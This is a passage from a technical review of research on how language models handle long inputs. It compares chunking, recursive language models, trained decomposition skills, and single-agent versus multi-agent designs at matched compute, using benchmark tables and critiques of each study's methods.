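*A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores for several models on six long-context benchmarks, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 72.3%, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, averaged 53.1%. Gemini's results ranged from 52.9% on LooGLE, a test of understanding long documents, to 88.1% on BrowseComp Long Context, which uses questions from web research. It scored 75.3% on MRCR, where the model has to pick out one of several similar requests in a long conversation.

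A strong model got more than a quarter of these questions wrong with inputs that filled an eighth of a million-token window. Some of the questions may be hard at any length, and only a run with the relevant passages alone, like Chroma's, could separate that difficulty from context rot. The scores are from April 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, so they probably underestimate what single models can now do.

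### Chunking a 128,000-token input

If accuracy falls as inputs get longer, splitting the input into chunks should help, as long as the workers' outputs include what the aggregator needs. Xu and colleagues tested this on six tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens and chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The workers and the aggregator were copies of the same model. The table compares a single pass with the best chunk size for two of the models. Scores are out of 100, but the measures differ between tasks.

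| Task | GPT-4o mini, single pass | GPT-4o mini, chunks | Llama 3.1 70B, single pass | Llama 3.1 70B, chunks |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Look up the value for a key | 60 | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| Find the *k*th smallest or largest number | 11 | 55 | 9 | 57 |
| Answer open questions | 23 | 42 | 56 | 63 |
| Answer questions with four options | 31 | 48 | 23 | 46 |
| Summarize a book | 13 | 15 | 19 | 28 |
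| Name a masked character in a script | 19 | 18 | 18 | 17 |

Chunking helped on every task except the masked-character one. The gain on key lookup is surprising because Xu and colleagues' theory places this task in the "trivial" regime, where both designs should do well. Both did with GPT-4o, but the two weaker models looked up keys much less reliably once the input filled their 128,000-token windows.

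The comparison somewhat favours chunking because it uses the chunk size that scored best, whereas a developer has to choose one in advance. Xu and colleagues found that for question answering and summarization, testing each size on five documents was enough to find one that performed as well as the best or nearly so. But a bad choice can lower scores sharply. On the four-option questions, Llama scored 15 with chunks of 1,000 tokens, 46 with 4,000 and 26 with 16,000. Guessing would score 25, so Llama's single pass was no better than chance, and such large swings between neighbouring sizes suggest a lot of noise.

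The summarization scores are weaker evidence than the rest because they come from ROUGE. ROUGE measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, not whether the summary keeps the clue that explains the ending.

In the character task, the model reads a long script in which one character's name is masked and must identify the character. The answer can depend on how other people address the character and on relationships that develop over many scenes. Llama scored only 4 with chunks of 1,000 tokens but 17 with chunks of 64,000, almost the same as its single pass. Cross-chunk dependence explains this pattern well, but the single pass failed more than four times out of five even with the whole script available.

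All of these models date from 2024, and chunking helped most where their single-pass scores had collapsed. Models that handle long inputs better have less to gain from it. In a single pass, GPT-4o already looked up keys perfectly, and it scored 33 on the number task, compared with 11 for GPT-4o mini. Even so, the cheaper GPT-4o mini with chunks beat GPT-4o's single pass on the number task by 22 points.

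### Why each worker must return two numbers

The number task also shows how much the result depends on the workers' instructions. For the pipeline to find the second-smallest number in the whole list, each worker must return the two smallest numbers in its chunk, or the aggregator may never receive the answer. Two are enough because only one number in the list is smaller than the answer, so the answer must be among the two smallest in its chunk.

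By the same reasoning, finding the tenth-smallest number requires the ten smallest numbers from each worker. For the median of 10,000 numbers in ten chunks, each worker would have to return its entire chunk, because all 1,000 of its numbers might lie below the median, unless the aggregator could ask follow-up questions. How well a problem splits therefore depends on the exact question as well as on the document.

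Xu and colleagues had a planner model write these instructions. The planner inferred from the original question that workers should return two numbers. Its prompts also outperformed prompts that simply told each worker to solve the task for its own chunk, on both number-finding and four-option questions. This is modest evidence that a model can find a good decomposition without human help, at least when the task is simple to state.

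The planner's instructions were not always this careful. For a four-option question about how people planned to dress for a graduation, they told each worker to report on one specific option but didn't say which. A worker whose pages supported two options would have had to drop one. The instructions also told the aggregator to write a "comprehensive overview" when the task was to choose a letter.

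Letting neighbouring chunks overlap by 1,000 tokens lowered Llama's score on open questions from 63 to 54 and left its score on the character task unchanged. Overlap can help only when related passages are close together, which they aren't in the tunnel example. Selecting passages by search instead of reading every chunk works when the question contains the words to look for. It raised Llama's key-lookup score from 15 to 81, but lowered its score on open questions from 56 to 38 at best.

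### Methods that fail on other datasets

In *Lost in Decomposition*, Guo, Su and colleagues (2026) studied several ways of handling long inputs in separate steps, including retrieval, and found that methods that did well on some datasets did poorly on others. They attribute this to splitting, which hides connections between parts of a document and so lowers accuracy on documents with strong internal dependencies. This agrees with the result on masked characters and suggests that a developer shouldn't trust a pipeline's score on one benchmark when the real documents are of another kind.

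Their remedy, CoDaR, estimates how strongly the parts of a document depend on one another and uses a splitting method only when that seems safe. It needs no training, and Guo and colleagues report more consistent results across datasets. But a rule based on the document alone isn't enough. A single worker can answer the steel question about the rail report but not the tunnel question, so a router would also have to consider what the councillor is asking.

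### How a recursive language model reads

In the systems so far, a developer or a planner fixes the split before anyone has read the text. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model decide while it works. The procedure is:

1. A program stores the entire input as a variable in a Python environment.
2. The main model, or root, receives the question and a short description of the input, such as its length and how to access it. It doesn't receive the input itself.
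3. The root writes code. The code can search the text, cut it up, or call a language model on any piece.
4. The program runs the code and keeps the results in variables. It shows the root only a shortened version of whatever the code printed.
5. The root writes more code, and the loop continues until it gives an answer or names the variable that contains one.

An ordinary agent with a search tool can also look things up in a long text, but everything it reads accumulates in its context window. In the recursive design, the window stays nearly empty. The answer can be longer than anything the model could write itself, because code can assemble it in a variable. The code also calls other models, so a three-line loop can start a thousand calls, while an orchestrator that has to write out every assignment can delegate only a few.

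A model may need to read very little of a long input to answer a question about it. In one run, the input was 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, and the question was who won a beauty pageant at a festival named after a vegetable stew. GPT-5 guessed from general knowledge that the stew was probably Filipino and searched the text for names of dishes and places. It found a promising passage and passed that document to another model call, which returned a name. Two more calls confirmed the name. The run cost about eight cents, and almost none of the tokens passed through a model.

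### Separating code from recursion

Zhang and colleagues vary the recursion depth. At depth 0, the root model can run code but can't call other models. At depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls can have their own environments and call further models. A depth-0 system is a single agent with a tool, which counts as end-to-end reasoning, so the test of decomposition is the comparison between depth 0 and depth 1.

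The table gives results for GPT-5 on four benchmarks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about software repositories, and BrowseComp+ has research questions like the one about the stew. OOLONG-Pairs uses the same data as OOLONG, but the model has to list all pairs of users that meet some condition. OpenCode, a standard coding agent, received the input as a file.

| System (GPT-5) | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
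| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Input length (tokens) | 23,000–4.2 million | 6–11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| Single pass | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarizing when the window fills up | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
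| Recursive model, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Recursive model, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5's single-pass score of zero on BrowseComp+ doesn't measure its reasoning, because the inputs were at least 20 times as long as its 272,000-token window. Some CodeQA inputs didn't fit either. In a smaller experiment with 20 questions and fewer documents, GPT-5 could read the input directly, and its accuracy dropped as the number of documents grew.

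On BrowseComp+ the system scored 88.0 without calling any other model, and calls added about three points. OpenCode, a conventional agent with the documents in a file, scored highest, though its advantage over the recursive models was small. Nearly all of the improvement on this benchmark comes from searching the text with code, so the results are evidence for tools rather than for splitting the reasoning among several calls.

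On OOLONG, by contrast, code alone (depth 0) lowered GPT-5's score from 44.0 to 36.0, while adding calls to other models (depth 1) raised it to 56.0. Without these calls, the root model tends to classify the questions by keywords, which are a poor guide to meaning. With them, it can have a model read each batch of lines and then count the labels by code. The benchmark has only 50 tasks here, so the 12-point lead over a single pass could be partly chance. The 20-point difference between depths 0 and 1 is more convincing. The calls added little to the average cost of a run, which was $0.37 at depth 0 and $0.43 at depth 1, compared with $0.14 for a single pass. They went to GPT-5 mini, which is weaker than the root model, so the improvement can't be due to a stronger model reading the lines.

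In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied input length from about 8,000 to about a million tokens. GPT-5's performance declined faster than the recursive model's as inputs grew, and the recursive model consistently performed better beyond about 16,000 tokens.

### What the pairs test measures

The most striking figures, 0.1 for a single pass and 58.0 at depth 1, come from OOLONG-Pairs. Zhang and colleagues call this task's difficulty quadratic because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of entries. The results may mean that recursion can handle relations between distant passages that an ordinary pipeline cannot.

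But the model can label each entry separately and leave the quadratic work of pairing to code. A typical task is to list all pairs of users who have each asked at least one question about a location or a number. Once every question has a label, a program can find the users who qualify and write out the pairs. The reading is as easy to split as in OOLONG because no worker needs to see two distant lines together.

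The length of the answer is probably a large part of why a single pass struggles. In one run the list contained 10,731 pairs. At ten tokens a pair, GPT-5 would have had to write more than 100,000 tokens without losing its place, while a program can produce the list with a double loop. This would explain why depth 0 already reaches 43.9. A version of GPT-5 that had the text in its context window and could also run code scored 24.7.

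Calls to other models still helped, by 14 points at depth 1 and 32 at depth 3, although there are only 20 tasks. At depth 1 they also cut the cost of a run from $0.69 to $0.33. So recursion improves the labelling, as it does on OOLONG. The tunnel question would be a much harder test, because somebody has to notice that a dry-ground assumption and a borehole survey belong together before any program can join them.

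### Weaker models and harder splits

Recursion was less reliable with Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model. On OOLONG, the model scored 36.0 in a single pass, 43.5 at depth 0 and 48.0 at depth 1, but 26.0 at depth 2. On CodeQA, it did best without any calls, scoring 66.0 against 56.0 at depth 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline at greater depths to syntax errors in the model's code, which every call with its own environment can repeat.

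Qwen3-Coder also made strange choices about when to delegate. In one run on OOLONG, it wrote a function that called a model once for every line, whereas GPT-5 typically made about ten calls for such a task. Zhang and colleagues had already added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's prompt about making too many calls. In a run on OOLONG-Pairs, it built a list of pairs in its first step, then repeated the procedure several times to check the list. It then ignored the stored list and gave a different, wrong answer, which in a pipeline would be a failure of the aggregator rather than the workers.

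Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of problems made up of many connected subproblems. It tests long reasoning, as its inputs aren't especially long. In one condition, the prompt included hints to decompose each problem by listing the subproblems and their dependencies, solving each subproblem in a separate call, and checking each answer before using it.

| System (GPT-5.2) | Overall | Math | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
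| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Single call | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Recursive model | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive model with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the recursive model did far better than the single call at chess and logic, where running code presumably helps a lot, and far worse at mathematics and computer science. With hints, it beat the single call in every subject. The hints didn't contain the solution to any particular problem, so they took less human work than the prompts of 2022, for which someone had to work out a procedure for each kind of task. But a capable model from late 2025 still decomposed problems badly in two of the five subjects until someone told it how.

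### Attempts to replicate the gains

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the study with two other open-weight models. The retrieval task was to find a number in unrelated text.

| System | DeepSeek v3.2, retrieval | Kimi K2, retrieval | DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | Kimi K2, OOLONG |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Single pass | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
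| Recursive model, depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

With recursion, DeepSeek's score on OOLONG rose from zero to 42.1, while Kimi's fell. Wang concludes that recursion helps models that can't handle long inputs by themselves. But the paper's appendix gives another reason for DeepSeek's zero. In a single pass, the model found the answers but explained them at length instead of using the required format, so the scoring program rejected them all. The increase may therefore come from better formatting, and it is poor evidence about long-context reasoning.

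Formatting also hurt the recursive runs. Instead of the answer, Kimi sometimes returned a line of code that would have printed it. Wang used 20 questions per condition and ran each once, so the drop from 100 to 85 on the retrieval task amounts to three questions. The OOLONG inputs had at most 65,536 tokens, half the length that Zhang and colleagues used, which makes Kimi's 86.6 hard to compare with GPT-5's 44.0. Still, both models did worse with recursion on a task they already did very well on without it. Recursion was also slow. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to answer a retrieval question in a single pass, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 at depth 2.

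One retrieval error illustrates a danger of narrow context. Asked about "special magic numbers" in the text, DeepSeek at depth 2 answered 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics. It had stopped using the text somewhere in the recursive calls and answered from general knowledge.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) challenges the original explanation more directly, concluding that recursion isn't the main cause of the gains. Its method also keeps the input in a programming environment, but the model uses signs of its own uncertainty to choose among several possible programs for examining the text, instead of calling itself. This matched or beat the recursive model. The paper also finds that the recursive model mostly does worse than a single pass when the input fits in the context window.

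This finding agrees with the depth-0 results on BrowseComp+, but on OOLONG it conflicts with what Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-5, whose context window was more than large enough for the input. Differences in models and tasks may explain the conflict, as they do within the original study, where the same change helped GPT-5 and hurt Qwen3-Coder on CodeQA.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) provides better evidence that delegation can help. Its main agent writes a script that starts many subagents at once, each with its own files, tools and ability to run code. Lumer and Paul compare this system with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-5 in both. On 199 synthetic OOLONG tasks with inputs of up to 4 million tokens, Codex scored 71.75% and the system with subagents scored 81.36%. Both had tools, so tools alone can't explain the difference, though the subagents may well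 have used more computation. Replacing GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the system with subagents raised its score to 89.77%, a gain almost as large as its lead over Codex.

*LCM* (2026) describes a design in which an ordinary program, rather than the model, decides when to summarize older material. Every summary keeps a pointer to the original text. The paper reports better results on OOLONG than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the mystery novel, such pointers would let the model find the left-handed housekeeper again, if it realized in the last chapter that it should go back and look for her.

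Most of this evidence rests on OOLONG, and a high score there may not predict performance on other tasks. Xiao and colleagues ranked 11 open-weight models by their scores on synthetic OOLONG and by their average on three benchmarks of realistic documents. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.17. All of the models were fairly small, and if most of them did badly on OOLONG, their ranking on it may be mostly noise. Even so, a developer who wants a pipeline for contracts or medical records would do better to test it on those documents.

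### Decomposition as a way to train one reader

Xiao and colleagues divide the ability to read long texts into skills for training, rather than dividing the task when the model runs. They train a single model on five skills: finding a passage, ignoring similar but wrong ones, combining information from several places, following logical relations between documents, and calculating with intermediate results.

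A program generates the training examples by inserting short codes, each with a question, at random places in unrelated documents. In one exercise on combining information, the setup of a geometry problem is in one medical text, its first part in another, and its second part in a financial report, so the model has to assemble the problem before solving it. The tunnel question requires the same kind of assembly, but the matching codes here make the connection much easier to spot.

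Reinforcement learning on about 4,000 such examples raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on the six long-context benchmarks from 46.3% to 54.0%. Training the same model on three other long-context reasoning datasets gave averages between 45.8% and 51.3%. The training inputs had at most 24,000 tokens, but the model also improved on test inputs of up to 128,000. When the researchers left out the exercises on combining information, the model scored lower on two of the benchmarks than it had before reinforcement learning.

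The claim that these five skills make up long-context reasoning is less secure. It rests partly on high correlations between scores on the skills and scores on realistic benchmarks, including 0.95 for simply finding a passage. Better models tend to do better on most tests, so high correlations would appear even if the skills weren't components of long-context reasoning. The experiment with missing exercises is more persuasive because it changes the training and measures the effect.

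The approach uses decomposition only in training, as in iterated amplification. Gemini 3 Pro's average was still 18 points higher, which leaves room for improvement from other sources.

It is still an open question whether to train a model to read long inputs better or to build a recursive system around the existing model. *π²* (2026) reports a score of 33.3 on OOLONG after training and 41.6 with a recursive model. But more than half of the recursive results were incomplete because the software overflowed the model's context, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Combining the two methods raised scores on some benchmarks and lowered them on others.

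Training can also make a model better at decomposing tasks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model that had struggled to write the necessary code, on about 1,000 examples of a larger model working recursively. As a recursive model, it scored a median of 28% higher across the four main benchmarks and ran more than three times as fast, because it made fewer mistakes. In a second experiment, they trained a four-billion-parameter model as a recursive model on MRCR conversations of up to 64,000 tokens with two similar requests. It also improved on conversations of up to a million tokens with eight similar requests.

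## One agent against several at equal compute

A multi-agent system can beat a single agent simply because it uses more compute. If five agents discuss a question for two rounds, the model runs ten times, so the system does more reasoning and makes several attempts at the question. Some of the experiments on chunking and recursive reading also did not hold compute equal, so extra compute may explain their results too.

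### Extra attempts without teamwork

A majority vote over five samples from one model is a fairer baseline for a five-agent team than a single greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Researchers call this voting method self-consistency. It can improve accuracy without any coordination between runs. For example, if a model answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from five runs will be right about 68% of the time. Real runs of one model tend to share mistakes, which makes the gain smaller.

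Another option is to let one agent generate a longer response. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate among copies of a model with one agent that had ten times the usual output budget and a prompt to try several approaches and check its work. On MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult exam questions, a single Qwen agent scored 66.7% using 619 tokens, while the debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. The comparison isn't entirely clean, since the prompts differed and the agent stopped long before using up its budget. The instruction to check its work lowered the score of another model, Ministral, on hard math problems from 24.7% to 18.7%.

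The same doubt applies to product claims, such as the 90.2% improvement that Anthropic reports for its multi-agent research system.

### Equal thinking tokens on multi-hop questions

Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument assumes an ideal reader, but they also tested real models on FRAMES and the four-hop questions of MuSiQue. These questions require several facts in sequence. A question in this style would be "Which river flows through the birthplace of the director of the film that won the main prize at Cannes in 1990?" The model has to identify the film (*Wild at Heart*), then its director (David Lynch), his birthplace (Missoula), and the river (the Clark Fork).

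Every system had the same budget of thinking tokens for a question. The single agent could spend it all in one call, while five multi-agent designs divided it evenly among their workers:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into steps, and each worker does one step after reading the earlier outputs.
- Parallel subtasks: a planner lists independent subtasks, which workers solve at the same time.
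- Parallel roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question.
- Debate: two agents answer, then criticize and correct each other's answers.
- Ensemble: several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

A judge selects the final answer in the ensemble and the debate, while in all the others an aggregator writes it from the workers' outputs. The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over both sets of questions and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

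| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.280 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.342 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.388 | 0.333 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.383 | 0.398 | 0.403 | 0.372 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.396 | 0.417 | 0.420 | 0.411 |
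| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.399 | 0.423 | 0.420 | 0.420 |

The single agent had the highest average at every budget of 500 tokens or more. At 10,000 tokens it led parallel roles, debate and the ensemble by less than a point, but it was still about four points ahead of sequential steps and three ahead of parallel subtasks, the two designs that split the question. Parallel subtasks probably do worse because the hops depend on one another. A worker cannot look up Lynch's birthplace until the earlier hops have identified Lynch. Each worker saw the full question and could work out the earlier hops itself, but it would then be repeating other workers' reasoning on a fraction of the budget.

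At 10,000 tokens the designs nearly tie overall, but the results differ between models. On the two open-weight models, the single agent averaged 35%, against 32% to 33% for roles, debate and the ensemble. On the two Gemini models, it averaged 50%, and each of those designs averaged about 52%. The clearest case is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate scored 45.8% and the single agent 42.8%. Their confidence intervals don't overlap, which is hard to reconcile with Tran and Kiela's statement that a single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with it, at every budget above 100 tokens. However, the interval for debate doesn't contain debate's own score, so the intervals are only a rough guide.

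The budgets were upper limits, and the single agent rarely came close to them. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, a single Qwen agent used an average of 1,307 per FRAMES question. The ensemble used 5,571 and reached the same accuracy, 26.3%.

Tran and Kiela also compared the single agent and the sequential system question by question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was correct on 124 of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, and only the sequential system was correct on another 72. In 23 of the 124, the sequential workers had reached the correct answer in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. More often they had drifted off topic, mentioning about ten people, places and things per question compared with the single agent's six. In the other 72, this wider search helped the sequential system, while the single agent had explored too little. Choosing the better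 system for each question would have given a score of 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent and 29% for the sequential system.

With no cap on thinking, the difference nearly disappeared for the newest model in the study. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% on MuSiQue as a single agent and 48.9% with sequential steps.

These experiments did not test long inputs. The prompts contained only the question, with no documents, so the models had to answer from memory. Splitting the work had its usual drawbacks, handoffs and a smaller budget for each worker, but with prompts this short the experiments could not show whether it also reduces context rot, its main potential benefit.

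### When the budget setting is only a suggestion

At 100 tokens, the sequential system beat the single agent by seven points on average, with most of the lead coming from Gemini. It led by almost 13 points on Gemini and by two on the open-weight models, where the program stopped the reasoning at the limit.

Google's documentation describes the thinking budget as a guide rather than a hard limit, and a system that makes several calls can overshoot on each one. When Tran and Kiela requested 100 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the single agent scored 36.8% with 84 reported thinking tokens, and the sequential system scored 65.4% with 281. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reported counts were close, at 89 and 73. But the visible reasoning was about 197 tokens for the single agent and 753 for the sequential system, so the reported counts may also be unreliable.

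At large budgets the mismatch is reversed. With 10,000 tokens requested, the reported count for Flash working alone on MuSiQue was 1,687 thinking tokens, but its visible text came to only about 359 tokens. The Gemini comparisons therefore equalize the requested token budget, not necessarily the computation the model performed.

A longer prompt narrowed the single agent's gap with the multi-agent designs. It told the model to identify ambiguities and weigh at least two interpretations before answering. On MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens, this raised Flash from 33.8% to 36.9%, above every multi-agent design. The prompt did not consistently help the open-weight models. Debate may therefore have an advantage on Gemini partly because the single agent stops reasoning too early.

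### Damaged notes

In theory, several agents can outperform one if the single agent uses its context poorly. To test this, Tran and Kiela let Qwen write its reasoning on MuSiQue questions, damaged that text, and had the model answer from the damaged version. Without damage, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential system 22.9%. When random tokens replaced 30% of the reasoning, the single agent still led, 24.3% to 21.7%. At 70% it fell behind, 20.0% to 22.5%. Masking 70% of the words also put the sequential system slightly ahead, but deleting 70% of them or inserting 30 irrelevant sentences did not.

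The predicted reversal did occur, but only under severe damage. The damage was to the single agent's own reasoning rather than to a document it had to read, so the test is a poor stand-in for context rot in a 120,000-token rail report. Even after losing 70% of the words in its reasoning, the agent scored 22.9%, only three points below its normal result, so many of its answers evidently didn't depend much on the details of what it had written.

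### Agents with tools

Companies use teams of agents mostly for work that questions answered from memory don't test. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, covers tasks that require tools and many steps. The researchers compared five architectures on six benchmarks with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 configurations. (This is not the Kim who led the FABLES study of novels.)

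One architecture was a single agent, and the others were teams. In independent teams, agents worked alone and the program joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralized teams had an orchestrator that assigned and checked the work, decentralized teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also let agents message each other. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the highest and lowest reported change for a team. The changes are relative, so +80.8% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

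| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
| --- | --- | ---: | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp+ | Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| Workbench | Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
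| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Averaged over all benchmarks and teams, the change was −0.3%. That average describes hardly any of the individual results.

The records of the runs may explain why financial analysis and Minecraft had such different results. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the grid and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three jobs were unnecessary, and messages about them used up tokens. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another company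 filings, and a third the effect on operations, without waiting for one another. A single agent tended to study these topics one after another and covered each too thinly.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 260 results and found that the better a single agent did on a task, the less a team added. They estimated that adding agents tends to lower the score when a single agent scores above about 45%. SWE-bench, PlanCraft and Finance Agent fit this rule. Workbench and Terminal-Bench fit it less well, since a decentralized team helped a little on Workbench despite the high single-agent score, and a centralized team did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench despite the low one. In a check on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 15, though each combination had only 20 tasks.

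The 45% figure is less certain than the general trend. It is the ratio of two coefficients, and the numerator, the effect of the number of agents, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results on the same benchmark are also correlated, so the 260 configurations provide less evidence than 260 independent experiments would. When Kim and colleagues accounted for this correlation, the term for diminishing returns from extra agents was no longer significant, and they describe it as a directional pattern. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they call the threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle."

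If the trend holds, teams should help on fewer existing tasks with each generation of models, because single-agent scores keep rising. Teams might still help on new and harder tasks. The models in this study go up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025.

The claim of equal compute is also questionable. Kim and colleagues state that all architectures had the same iteration limit and the same total of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. But they report that the single agent averaged 7 turns and the hybrid teams 44, with a coordination overhead of 515%. Their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that hybrid teams used about five times as many tokens as a single agent.

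### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. Failure rates differed much less. The single agent failed 53% of the tasks, centralized teams failed 54%, and independent teams failed 63%, or 1.2 times as many as the single agent. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

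The larger numbers are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's records. They fit a plausible mechanism. An independent team's program joins the outputs without comparing them, so one agent's mistake goes straight into the result, whereas an orchestrator can catch it. Even a majority vote would filter out some of those mistakes, so the poor results of independent teams are weak evidence about sampling and voting. In the statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect of its own once the other measures were included, although it seemed to do more harm where a single agent already performed well.

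The full model has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning that it explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations it was not fitted to. A much simpler version, which used only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360. The detailed measures of coordination therefore improved the model's predictions very little.

It did better at choosing between designs, picking the best of the five architectures for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a model based on capability alone. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and predicting success rates on an unseen benchmark proved difficult, so the 87% may not hold for a new kind of task.

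### Nine studies against a stronger opponent

In the November 2026 preprint that introduced the PACE framework, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the published tables of nine studies, including the two above. Five of the nine reported both a greedy answer and a sampled baseline, such as a majority vote, for the same models and benchmarks, which gave 318 comparisons. The multi-agent system beat the greedy answer in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. Only 15 of those 53 wins over the greedy answer had exceeded the usual margin of statistical error.

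A 2025 study of debate by Choi and others, reworked in the audit, shows how this happens. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, accuracy was:

| Method | Accuracy |
| --- | ---: |
| One run | 0.670 |
| Debate, five agents and two rounds | 0.715 |
| Majority vote over five samples | 0.747 |

The five samples in the vote are the answers the five agents gave before debating. Counting votes at that point would have used less compute than debating and been about three points more accurate, even though debate appears to add 4.5 points.

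Sajjadi Mohammadabadi draws a general rule from such cases. A baseline that does at least as well as the team with no more compute rules out a benefit from coordination, but to establish a benefit over a baseline, the team has to beat one that had at least as much compute. The rule also helps interpret the results of Kim and colleagues, whose budgets are unclear. If the teams used more tokens than the single agent, their losses in Minecraft are even more convincing, but their gains in financial analysis may partly reflect the extra tokens.

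Across the nine studies, teams scored on average 4.2 points below baselines that were sampled or had matched resources. This average doesn't estimate how often teams help in general, because six of the nine studies were already skeptical audits, and the audit took only 18 comparisons from Kim and colleagues, all on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, which leaves out the large gains in financial analysis. Only one study had a positive average, of two points, and it compared published curves of accuracy against cost without matching compute on each question.

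The quality of the teams matters too. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested automatically designed multi-agent systems. In the audit, these scored on average 0.7 points below a greedy answer and 4.1 points below self-consistency. But on a dataset where the paper compared them with expert-designed systems, the expert designs did better at lower cost. Results for automatic designs may therefore understate how well careful designs perform.

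### How many samples is a debate worth?

Matching a vote to a debate takes some arithmetic, because agents in a debate also read one another's answers. Let *K* be the number of agents and *T* the number of rounds, and suppose one sample costs *c* tokens of prompt and *ℓ* tokens of output. The debate makes *KT* calls, which cost *KT*(*c* + *ℓ*) tokens. From the second round on, each agent also reads the latest answers of its *K* − 1 peers, which adds (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*ℓ* tokens. Dividing the total by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples that the same tokens would buy:

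*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*,

where *r* = *ℓ*/(*c* + *ℓ*) is the share of a sample's tokens that are output. For five agents, two rounds and *r* = 0.5,

*k* = 5 × 2 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20.

If the prompt and the answer are 500 tokens each, the ten calls use 10,000 tokens and the 20 messages that agents read add another 10,000. A vote over five samples would use a quarter of the total. With a third round, the debate uses as many tokens as 35 samples.

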